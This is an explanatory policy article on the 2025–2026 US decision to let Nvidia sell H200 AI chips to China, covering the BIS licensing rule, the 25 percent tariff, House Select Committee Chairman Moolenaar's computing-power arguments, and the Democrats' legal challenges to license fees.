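# The House Select Committee on the CCP and Nvidia H200 and Blackwell Sales to China

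## What did the Trump administration decide about Nvidia chip sales to China?

Nvidia, a California company, designs most of the chips used to train and run large AI models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful of these chips to China. In late 2025 President Donald Trump's administration considered letting Nvidia sell China a scaled-down chip from its newest family, Blackwell. It decided against that, and on December 8 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, the most powerful chip of the previous family, Hopper, in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue. Some of the sharpest objections in Congress came from the House's select committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, or CCP (the Select Committee), whose chairman, John Moolenaar of Michigan, is a Republican, like Trump.

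The House set up the Select Committee in January 2023 to investigate competition with China and recommend policy. The committee holds hearings, sends letters to companies and officials, and publishes reports, but it cannot send a bill to the House floor. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee have jurisdiction over export law, so any law the Select Committee's members want has to go through those committees or be attached to a larger bill. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls day to day, writing the rules and granting licenses.

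### How US rules measure a chip

Export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the numbers in each operation

The operations are the multiplications and additions that make up nearly all of a neural network's computation. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length offsets much of that difference. If the results differ across bit lengths, the highest result counts. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's guide to the rules, gets the same number from the 16-bit rate (989.5 × 16).

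| Chip | Family | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | Hopper | about 2,370 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | Hopper | about 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B30A (reported) | Blackwell | about 30,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| B300 | Blackwell | about 60,000 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s |

The H200 has about 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, the chip that Nvidia weakened for China to comply with earlier US limits. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gives a ratio of 13, but it compares the H200's rate for "sparse" calculations, a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the headline number, with the H20's ordinary rate. The two chips have similar memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, so the H20 was more useful for running finished models than one would expect from its TPP.

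The Blackwell figures are based on 4-bit operations (for the B300, about 15,000 × 4). The B30A was only a proposal, so its row uses reported specifications. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank critical of the sales, described the B30A as having half the performance of the B300 at half the price.

### From the H20 ban to the H200

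On April 9, 2025, the U.S. government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China, which in practice was a ban. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20 chips that quarter (Nvidia, 2025).

The administration reversed itself in July, when Nvidia announced that officials had promised licenses. In August, the administration set the condition that Nvidia and its rival AMD give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. Democrats on the Select Committee took up the dispute over whether the government may lawfully charge for permission to export. The government issued licenses the same month, but few sales followed. According to ITIF (2025), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, Beijing decided in September to ban Chinese firms from buying Nvidia products. Nvidia's annual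 report put its revenue under the H20 licenses at about $60 million, 15 percent of which is $9 million.

Nvidia was meanwhile lobbying to sell the B30A to China. On October 29 Trump told reporters he expected to discuss Blackwell chips with China's president, Xi Jinping, whom he met in South Korea the next day. Afterwards he said they had talked about chips but not about Blackwell. In early November Reuters cited a report in The Information, a technology publication, that the White House had told federal agencies it would not let Nvidia sell the B30A to China. The Institute for Progress later described the B30A as a chip that Trump had "denied to China" in trade negotiations.

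A month later, Trump approved sales of the H200 to China. His December 8 announcement limited sales to approved customers and excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the offer also covered AMD's comparable MI325X. The H200 was weaker than the chip he had just refused, but far stronger than anything Nvidia could legally sell in China at the time.

### The rule of January 13, 2026

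The export rules changed when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15, two days after its release, rather than with the announcement on social media. Officials had previously started from a presumption that they would deny a license. Under the revision, they review an application case by case if the chip is already on sale in the United States and has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within these limits, but the B30A exceeds the first, with a TPP of about 30,000.

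The relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Applications to ship from a third country, or to a Chinese company's data center elsewhere in Asia, still face a presumption of denial, as do applications without the certifications that BIS asks for. Officials can still refuse an application that has all the certifications.

The exporter must first certify that sales to China will not delay any order from a US customer or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for US users. Exports to China and Macau may also total no more than half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States. BIS's preamble measures this in shipments of the product, while the regulation itself uses aggregate TPP, but the two methods give the same answer for a single model. The US total runs from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the application,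 so the ceiling rises with every further US sale. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, has estimated that Nvidia may have sold around 2 million H200s in the United States, which would allow about 1 million for China.

Before any shipment leaves, a laboratory must test the chips to confirm that their TPP, memory and connection speed to other chips do not exceed the figures in the application. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there, and have no stake in the buyer or the seller. It may test a sample from each batch.

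The last group of conditions concerns the customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons users, and describe the physical security at the site. It must also have the buyer explain how it screens its own clients, because a company that rents out computing power can let others use the chips remotely. The exporter must list any intended remote users from eight places, including China and Russia. A buyer that rents out capacity may not share model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) with anyone not disclosed in the license, unless BIS agrees. BIS has committed to checking these certifications routinely, but much of the information comes from the Chinese buyer, and the exporter can only pass it on.

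### How a tariff collects the 25 percent

The rule contains no fee. The money comes from a tariff in a proclamation that Trump signed the next day, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The proclamation imposes a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips starting January 15. It relies on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. The body of the proclamation does not contain the word "China".

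The tariff applies because the BIS rule requires H200s bound for China to undergo laboratory testing in the United States. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips, which would normally have no reason to pass through the country on their way to China. To meet the requirement, Nvidia imports the chips, pays the tariff, has them tested and exports them again. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules that out.

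The proclamation exempts chips that stay in the country from the tariff, including those imported for US data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer and industrial products, and government use. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the tariff covers chips in two ranges: a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, and a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls in the lower range and AMD's MI325X in the upper one.

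The tariff applies to the value of the import, so it differs slightly from the revenue share that Trump had announced, which would have applied to the final sale. In its report for the quarter ending July 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) told investors that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers and did not expect to. TechInsights had expected in December 2025 that Chinese demand might let Nvidia raise its prices enough to cover the charge or more.

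### The administration's reasons

Officials defended the decision partly by arguing that withholding the H200 protected little if Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could already offer systems in the same class. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives Huawei's Ascend 910C a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,032, about three quarters of the H200's, and two thirds of the H200's memory bandwidth. Huawei can make up some of the difference by wiring more chips together. Moolenaar based much of his case on how many chips Huawei can produce.

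The administration also wanted Chinese developers to keep depending on American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, said in a statement reproduced in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* that sales "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem." Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had long made the commercial version of this argument. Fortune (2025) reported his complaint that export controls encourage Chinese alternatives and freeze American companies out. ITIF broadly agreed, arguing that the earlier ban had given Beijing the protected market it wanted for its own chipmakers, and that the H200 was in any case no longer Nvidia's best product.

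Then there was the money. Trump presented the 25 percent as a gain for American taxpayers.

The dependence and revenue arguments both require China to buy the chips, and the administration's own people could see early that it might not. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had defended selling China chips a step behind the best as a way to take business from Huawei. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), a Bloomberg notice published the day BIS released its rule, already pointed to Sacks's remark that China was "rejecting" the H200.

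### What reached China

Washington issued the first H200 license in February 2026, allowing sales of small amounts to specific customers. When Nvidia filed its annual report, it had earned nothing under the program and did not know whether China would let any of the chips in. By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies they could buy limited quantities for training models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted its companies to favor Chinese processors for running models.

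Deliveries followed on a small scale. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the first chips had gone to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's US license was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In a filing that month, Nvidia described shipments as "a fraction" of what Washington allowed. They made up less than 1 percent of its quarterly data center revenue of $89.0 billion, or less than $890 million. Nvidia had also written off $0.4 billion on H200 stock and purchase commitments in the first half of its fiscal year. Its forecast for the next quarter assumed no data center computing revenue from China.

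Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 25 but has since stopped shipping them, Colette Kress said on November 17. Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, said the company's forecast included no such sales. She gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent, according to the Reuters account in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At 25 percent of the sale price, the government would collect $600 million, though the tariff applies to the import value, which may well be lower. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of "national security dynamics" making "major changes in our marketplace," as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

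In early November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval for large-scale import to the mainland. One source said that several big internet companies had each received about 10,000 in recent months. Small numbers had also come in through intermediaries.

The Hong Kong figure deserves some caution because it does not fit easily with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion in sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter covered all 600,000 chips, each would have sold for $4,000, a small fraction of the price of an H200. If the stockpile is that large, most of it must lie outside those sales. Nvidia did not answer Reuters's questions about the stockpile.

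Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's hardware. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with the export rules. The cards' combined list price was more than $35 billion, nearly fifteen times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October 25.

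## Why did Moolenaar oppose the sales, and how strong is his argument about computing power?

On October 29, 2025, the day Trump said he might discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chips with Xi, Moolenaar wrote on X that selling China the company's best AI chip "would be akin (to) giving Iran weapons grade uranium" (Freifeld, *Republican lawmaker says don't give China Nvidia's Blackwell chip*, 2025). He wanted the chips to go to American AI companies instead. Nvidia replied that chip controls had given the United States no advantage in AI and that China had "more than enough domestic chips" for its military (StratNews Global, *US Experts Oppose Nvidia Chip Sales To China*).

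The uranium comparison suggests that any amount is too much, but Moolenaar's usual argument is about how much computing power China has in total. He had already accepted some sales in principle in August, when he proposed letting China buy chips slightly better than its own while capping its total computing power (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, 2025).

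The Select Committee responded to the H200 decision in a post on X on December 9, the day after Trump announced it. Fox Business' *Schumer accuses Trump of 'selling out America' after greenlighting Nvidia AI chip* attributes the post to the committee, while the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Reed & Congressional Colleagues Warn Trump's U-Turn on AI Chip Sales* attributes a sentence of it to Moolenaar. The post warned that H200s could help China "catch up to America in total compute" and strengthen its military and surveillance. It said the H200 had 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than China's best chip, the same figures the Institute for Progress had published two days earlier.

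In the post, Moolenaar also warned Nvidia that China would "rip off its technology" and mass-produce it (The National, *Nvidia and Trump criticised after China H200 announcement*, 2025). This warning is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If Chinese factories cannot make enough good chips, a copied design would not help them much, and smugglers had already been bringing in Nvidia chips that China could copy.

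### The December 12 letter

Moolenaar made his full case in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which the House Select Committee on China (2025) published. He was responding to a Bloomberg report on the reasons for the H200 decision. White House officials had reportedly concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 linked Ascend chips, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 Blackwells. They also expected Huawei to have the capacity to make "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026.

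Moolenaar conceded that one CloudMatrix system beats one NVL72. But it needs more than five times as many chips to do so (384 ÷ 72 = 5.3), and China is short of chips. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 such systems in total by 2027, even on aggressive assumptions, against almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia systems.

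Moolenaar next argued in the letter that the 910C was not really a Chinese product. TechInsights had taken the chip apart and found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. TSMC had made nearly three million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) for a Huawei shell company. Because Huawei could no longer get dies this way, Moolenaar doubted that China could produce the 910C "at scale, or even at all."

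The foreign parts are well documented, but "or even at all" goes too far. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have enough capacity to make Ascend processors in meaningful volumes. The tighter constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make about 430,000 910Cs that year, using stockpiled or smuggled HBM. That is far fewer than the "few million" that reportedly influenced the White House.

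Moolenaar also called Huawei's next design, the 910D, "a step backward in capability" and took this as an admission that Chinese factories could not match the 910C. His source was a July 2025 article on AInvest, an investment-news site. AIwire (2025) had reported in April that Huawei wanted the 910D to compete with Nvidia's H100, which has the same processing power as the H200.

Moolenaar could have cited better evidence for his claim. Huawei published a roadmap in September, and McGuire pointed out that both Ascend 950 chips planned for 2026 had a lower TPP than the 910C. A post on the SemiWiki forum identifies the 910D as one of these, the 950DT. Epoch AI's figures imply a TPP of about 8,000 for the 950 (1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second × 8), two thirds of the 910C's 12,032. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because SMIC can make small ones with fewer defects. That explanation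 would support Moolenaar's reading.

However, he was also wrong that the 910D used a less advanced manufacturing process than the 910C. The process Epoch AI describes for the 950 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, practically equal to the 114 million the Institute for Progress gives for TSMC's 7-nanometer process. The 950DT also has more memory bandwidth than the 910C, at 4.0 terabytes per second compared with 3.2.

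The letter's figure for the US share, "roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing power," comes from a June 2025 analysis by Epoch AI. That analysis covers an incomplete set of known GPU clusters, which are large groups of AI chips wired together, and sorts them by host country. Chinese companies can legally rent chips in American data centers, so a cluster's location doesn't always show who uses it. The figure is good evidence of a large US lead, but it doesn't cover all of the world's AI computing power.

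Moolenaar's main claim is that "aggregate computing power – not theoretical per-chip efficiency – will remain the engine of progress." Developers can link many weaker chips to train a large model, and they need still more chips to run it for users. On this view, whether China can get millions of chips matters more than whether those chips are a generation behind.

Moolenaar presented his argument as loyalty to President Trump. He wrote that Trump's controls had been "highly effective" and that the H200 decision risked undercutting an advantage Trump had won in his first term. He was only partly right to credit Trump. Trump's first administration began the restrictions on chipmaking equipment, which now hold back Huawei's production, but President Joe Biden's administration banned the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022.

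Moolenaar asked Lutnick for a briefing by January 15, 2026, on the evidence behind the decision, but did not ask him to reverse it. It is unclear whether he got the briefing. He requested further briefings in his letters of January 14 and January 28, but did not mention the earlier one in either.

### How much computing power would China gain?

By January 2026 Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s. If Nvidia had delivered 2 million, their TPP would have equaled that of about 2.6 million Ascend 910Cs:

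2,000,000 × 15,832 ÷ 12,032 ≈ 2,630,000

Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. The orders equaled more than four years of production at that rate. The real gap may be wider, since McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs only 60 percent as well as an H100.

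However, Nvidia appears to have delivered only a small share of the chips ordered in the quarter to October 25, when it sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a later study from the Institute for Progress (IFP), gives a reported price of about $27,000 per H200 for Chinese buyers. At that price, the quarter's sales would amount to about 89,000 chips, less than 5 percent of the orders.

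In its October 2025 study of the B30A, the Institute for Progress tried to estimate how chip exports would affect the overall competition in computing power between the United States and China. It assumed that US companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and Chinese companies 167,000. It also assumed that three quarters of the US-designed chips not sent to China would stay in the United States and the rest would go to US partners. With no exports to China and no smuggling, the US lead would be 6.89 million × 0.75 ÷ 167,000, or about 31 times.

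The researchers then varied how many chips reached China and whether manufacturers could make extra chips to meet Chinese demand or had to divert chips from other customers.

| Chips reaching China in 2026 | US lead if supply can grow | US lead if supply is fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31x | 31x |
| Smuggled chips only, 4% of planned US output | 11.7x | 11.2x |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0x | 3.3x |
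| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4x | 1.7x |
| Large sales by the whole US industry | 1.6x | 0.9x (China leads) |

These ratios cover only chips made in 2026. IFP put the US lead in existing AI supercomputers at about fivefold. Because Chinese production is so small, smuggling 4 percent of US output is enough to cut the 2026 lead by almost two thirds.

IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) applied the same method to the H200. It assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much as they would have on B30As but get 70 percent of the computing power, and that some Blackwell smuggling would continue. It estimated that a Chinese lab could match an American training cluster with H200s at about 50 percent higher cost.

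Without exports or smuggling, the study put the US lead at 21 to 49 times. With unrestricted H200 sales, the United States would still be ahead, by 1.2 to 6.7 times according to the summary. The range is wide partly because Blackwells can perform 4-bit calculations and Hoppers cannot, and IFP did not know how far American developers would learn to use them. The body of the study gives 2.1 to 6.7 times if they do and 1.3 to 4.0 times if they do not, so its lowest figure is slightly higher than the summary's.

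BIS's January rule limits sales, but IFP's 2026 study found that the roughly one million H200s it could permit would provide about four times the computing power of China's own 2026 chip output. Epoch AI's newer estimate of Chinese output implies a smaller effect. It expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s, so a million H200s would roughly double the supply. Much of the difference may arise because Epoch AI includes chips that Huawei builds with stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

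Moolenaar was right about the size of the gap, although Huawei has done better than many people expected. The Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and Epoch AI now puts Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000. Using Epoch AI's 2026 figure for Huawei in IFP's B30A calculation lowers the US lead without exports from 31 times to about 22 times. But Nvidia has grown too. Epoch AI expects it to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, which leaves Huawei with less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output.

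Sales to China can also reduce the computing power available to Americans. In a letter of January 14, published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), Moolenaar praised the requirement that exports not delay US orders, but explained why Nvidia might be unable to meet it. Chinese orders far exceeded the roughly 700,000 H200s in stock, and making more would require an already scarce type of memory that Blackwells also use.

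In March, IFP found weak public evidence that selling existing H200s to China would hurt US customers, but strong evidence that making new ones would. It estimated that every 100,000 new H200s could delay about 75,000 Blackwell B200s, so the United States would lose 1.7 times the processing power that China gained. By then, Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for China.

### The replies from Sacks, Nvidia and other skeptics

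Sacks called the H200 a "lagging" chip, and the administration justified the sale partly by its 18-month lag behind Nvidia's latest, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. The lag was real but not very reassuring in December 2025, because IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still used mainly chips from the H200's Hopper generation. The administration's argument has become stronger with time, since IFP expected Hoppers to remain useful for training leading models only through 2026 or somewhat beyond.

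Sacks's argument about taking market share from Huawei is weaker. Huawei has been selling what it can make, so imports would meet demand it cannot supply rather than displace its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reported that the company expected AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion based on existing orders. Beijing's later instruction to buy H200s for training and favor Chinese chips for running models also protected Huawei's market, while H200s filled the gap in training, where Huawei's chips are weakest.

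His admission that China was "rejecting our chips" does weaken Moolenaar's argument in one respect, because the sales cannot do the damage that IFP modeled if Beijing keeps most H200s out. But Beijing could reverse that decision whenever Chinese companies needed the chips badly enough.

Nvidia blamed "three years of overbroad export controls" for helping foreign competitors. Some evidence supports this. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported that DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its V4 model so that the two would work well together, and did not offer Nvidia the same. But China also rejected the H20 when Washington allowed it, so selling more chips would not necessarily have kept Chinese developers loyal to Nvidia. IFP thought that Chinese developers would help improve Huawei's software in any case, voluntarily or under pressure.

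A more basic objection is that chips no longer decide the outcome of the AI contest. In *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes Real Battleground*, Hsu argues that denying China a class of chips causes "short-term friction", but China can substitute other hardware and adapt its systems. He thinks the contest is moving from training models to using them in factories, government and the military.

Epoch AI's figures give this some support. Huawei's 950DT might offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, and bandwidth often matters most when running a model. But putting AI into every factory and government office requires a great many chips, and Huawei's production is limited. In June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) acknowledged China's strengths in engineering and energy but still considered computing power likely to be the decisive factor.

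### DeepSeek and military use

Moolenaar turned to the risk of military use in a letter of January 28, 2026, which the House Select Committee on China (2026) also published. The Select Committee had obtained Nvidia documents about the chipmaker's work with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had surprised American developers a year earlier. Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently. According to an internal report, training DeepSeek's V3 model took only 2.788 million hours of computing on H800 chips, which a cluster of 10,000 H800s could complete in less than 12 days. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China and sold it there until US controls covered it in 2023.

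The documents complicate Moolenaar's December argument. He had told Lutnick that total computing power mattered more than efficiency, but now he was complaining that better engineering had given DeepSeek "near-frontier performance" on weaker chips. These positions are compatible because efficient developers can do more with every additional chip. Still, the DeepSeek case shows that an advantage in chips does not necessarily produce a proportional advantage in capabilities.

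His evidence of military use came mainly from two think tanks. He cited a March 2025 brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies for the claim that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was using DeepSeek models in military hospitals and planning units. He also cited an October 2025 Jamestown Foundation report, which drew on Chinese procurement records, for the claim that the PLA was testing DeepSeek-based tools for command and intelligence work. DeepSeek publishes its model weights for anyone to download, which weakens this evidence against the company. The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* also mentioned an earlier Reuters report that US officials believed DeepSeek was aiding China's military.

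Moolenaar did not accuse Nvidia of knowingly helping the PLA. He acknowledged that DeepSeek had looked like an ordinary civilian company at the time and was on no US blacklist. He argued that if Nvidia could not tell, other exporters could not reliably certify their customers either.

Nvidia answered that China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare," and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. "Millions" is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 Ascends in 2025, unless Nvidia was counting older or simpler chips. Nvidia also didn't address Moolenaar's concern that a civilian company could use Nvidia's chips to build a model that the military could then use.

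In his letter, Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department for clearer guidance on keeping the chips from military users, and for rules on the use of Chinese AI models in the United States. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release issued the next day, repeated his demand for rigorous enforcement "even if such enforcement effectively prevents H200 exports to the PRC altogether." He wrote in the letter that sales to supposedly civilian buyers in China would "inevitably" violate the military-use restrictions. If he is right, no exporter can truthfully give the certification that the January rule requires, and BIS has no grounds to approve any H200 sales to China.

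## What did the committee's Democrats say, and how did their position change?

For most of 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the Select Committee's ranking member (its senior Democrat), agreed with the Republican chairman, Moolenaar, about chips. In January the two urged the White House to consider controlling the chips DeepSeek relied on and to tighten the rules for shipments through third countries, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025).

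After Trump approved H200 exports, Krishnamoorthi called them "a profound national security mistake" and a gift to China, as quoted in IANS's *Trump's chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry*. He wanted the government instead to "strengthen guardrails", build more advanced capacity in the United States and ensure that American workers benefited. Those are goals more than a policy, but he had also co-sponsored a bill that would have blocked the sales.

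Krishnamoorthi had been making a related complaint since July, when the administration reversed its H20 ban. He and Gregory Meeks of New York, the ranking member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Lutnick to object that officials were calling the H20 restrictions a "negotiating chip" in trade talks. They said that this contradicted Kessler's sworn testimony and that foreign governments would conclude that the right chief executive could get any policy reversed (Select Committee Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi and Meeks to Trump Administration* (2025) summarizes the letter). In November, Krishnamoorthi also opposed sales of Blackwell-class chips to Saudi and Emirati companies, citing their ties to Beijing.

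Many of the Democrats who attacked the H200 decision were not on the Select Committee. Meeks said national security was "for sale," and eight Democratic senators issued a joint statement against the decision. Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren also wrote to Kessler to demand an explanation. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii, a committee member, took a position similar to Krishnamoorthi's in a statement five months later.

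### Can the government charge for an export license?

Democrats also had a legal objection, beginning with the 15 percent share of H20 revenue that Trump announced in August 2025. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and requiring a company to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from an export looks very much like a tax on that export.

Congress added a narrower ban in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues licenses. The act prohibits the government from charging fees in connection with license applications, so a payment could be illegal even if a court decided it was not a tax. House members applied this argument to the H200 in a January 12, 2026 letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Amo (2026), a Rhode Island Democrat who is not on the Select Committee. They called the 25 percent charge "likely illegal"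 and asked how the administration planned to collect it despite the ban.

If the government earns money from every license, officials have an incentive to approve more chips than is safe, and companies with more to offer may get better treatment. Meeks has raised a similar suspicion about Nvidia's $25 million donation to Trump's White House ballroom project, which he said came "a month or two" before the H200 approval. Huang testified that the donation was unrelated to the discussions of export controls, according to ABC News' *'This is only the beginning'* (2026).

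Moolenaar had similar doubts about the government's 15 percent cut. In August 2025 he told Axios that there were "questions about the legal basis" for it, and that it should not set a precedent that gave officials a reason to grant licenses. White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that the administration could find "novel ways of raising historic revenue" while protecting national security, according to Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips* (2025). His reply answers the security concern, if one accepts that the H20 was harmless, but does not address whether the charge was legal.

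The best defense of the original arrangement was probably that Nvidia had agreed to it, and a voluntary payment is not a tax. Testimony from Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has since undermined that defense. Teter told lawmakers on December 2, 2026, that he had informed the administration Nvidia would not pay because he saw no legal basis for the charge, according to News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026). If Nvidia held to that position, the government never received its share of the H20 sales.

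### Does the tariff solve the legal problem?

The administration collects its 25 percent of the H200's value as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing. Meeks described this as a workaround, saying that officials "came up with a system to put in a regulation" after Teter rejected the first deal. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told lawmakers that the charge was "a regulation," not a revenue share or an agreement.

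The tariff makes the charge easier to defend legally. The Constitution bans taxes on exports but not on imports, and the tariff was imposed under section 232, a law about imports. Importers also pay the duty at the border rather than as part of a license application, so the government can argue that the 2018 ban on fees does not apply.

However, the tariff falls mainly on chips that are being exported. In *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886), the Supreme Court described the constitutional ban as covering duties imposed on goods because of their intended export. A challenger could argue that the H200 tariff fits that description, and that the license carries a fee because nobody can use it without paying 25 percent.

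A court might rule either way, but someone would first have to sue. Nvidia has the clearest grounds because it pays the tariff, but it depends on the same administration for its licenses. The tariff also doesn't fix the incentive problem, because the government still collects more money when it approves more chips.

### The BIS License Fee Prohibition Act

Krishnamoorthi and Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California tried to address this enforcement problem on November 10, 2025, a month before the H200 decision. Kamlager-Dove is not on the Select Committee but is the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs subcommittee that oversees BIS. Their BIS License Fee Prohibition Act would bar the government from collecting any fee charged in connection with an export license or committing the money to spending. The government would have to refund any fee it had collected to the license holder.

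The sponsors believed license fees were already illegal, so the bill's main purpose was to create a remedy. Krishnamoorthi called it "a new pathway to enforcing the law" in Select Committee Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Kamlager-Dove Introduce Legislation to Stop Trump's Illegal Pay-to-Play Scheme* (2025). Kamlager-Dove warned that without such a law, the government could sell licenses "to the highest bidder" and extort American companies that wanted to compete abroad.

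The bill's sponsors had the 15 percent deal in mind, and their wording probably would not cover the 25 percent tariff. The government would argue that an import duty is not a license fee, a dispute that already exists under the 2018 law.

Congress does not appear to have acted on the bill, which will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027. Kamlager-Dove may be in a good position to revive it, since she has said she plans to chair her subcommittee once Democrats have the majority.

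### Khanna's two- or three-year rule

Krishnamoorthi announced on January 5, 2026, that he was stepping down as ranking member after three years but would stay on the committee. He gave no reason, though The Washington Times (2026) noted that he was running for the Senate. He was succeeded by Ro Khanna, a progressive whose California district includes parts of Silicon Valley.

Khanna had already broken with the committee's hawks. In 2024 he was the only Democrat on the committee to vote against the stand-alone bill to force ByteDance to sell TikTok, and he visited China in September 2025, according to The Star's *TikTok-ban critic with 'economic patriotism' agenda to lead Democrats* (2026).

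Khanna spoke to reporters about chips on February 11, after his first hearing as ranking member. He opposed sending China Blackwell or Rubin chips, but said that "after we have a two-year, three-year advantage" he was fine with selling American chips for use in "refrigerators and dishwashers." He stopped short of endorsing the H200 decision, the Reuters reporter Nellis wrote, but his openness to older Hopper chips was a change from Krishnamoorthi's position.

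The appliance example doesn't help much with the H200, which is a data center chip. The rule is also ambiguous. If Khanna meant the age of the chip, the H200 did not meet the rule when Trump approved it in December 2025, because Nvidia had released it in 2024, less than two years earlier. It passed the two-year mark during 2026 and will pass the three-year mark in 2027. The ban on Blackwells would not last long on this reading either, because Nvidia began shipping them in quantity around the end of 2024 and they are reaching the two-year mark about now.

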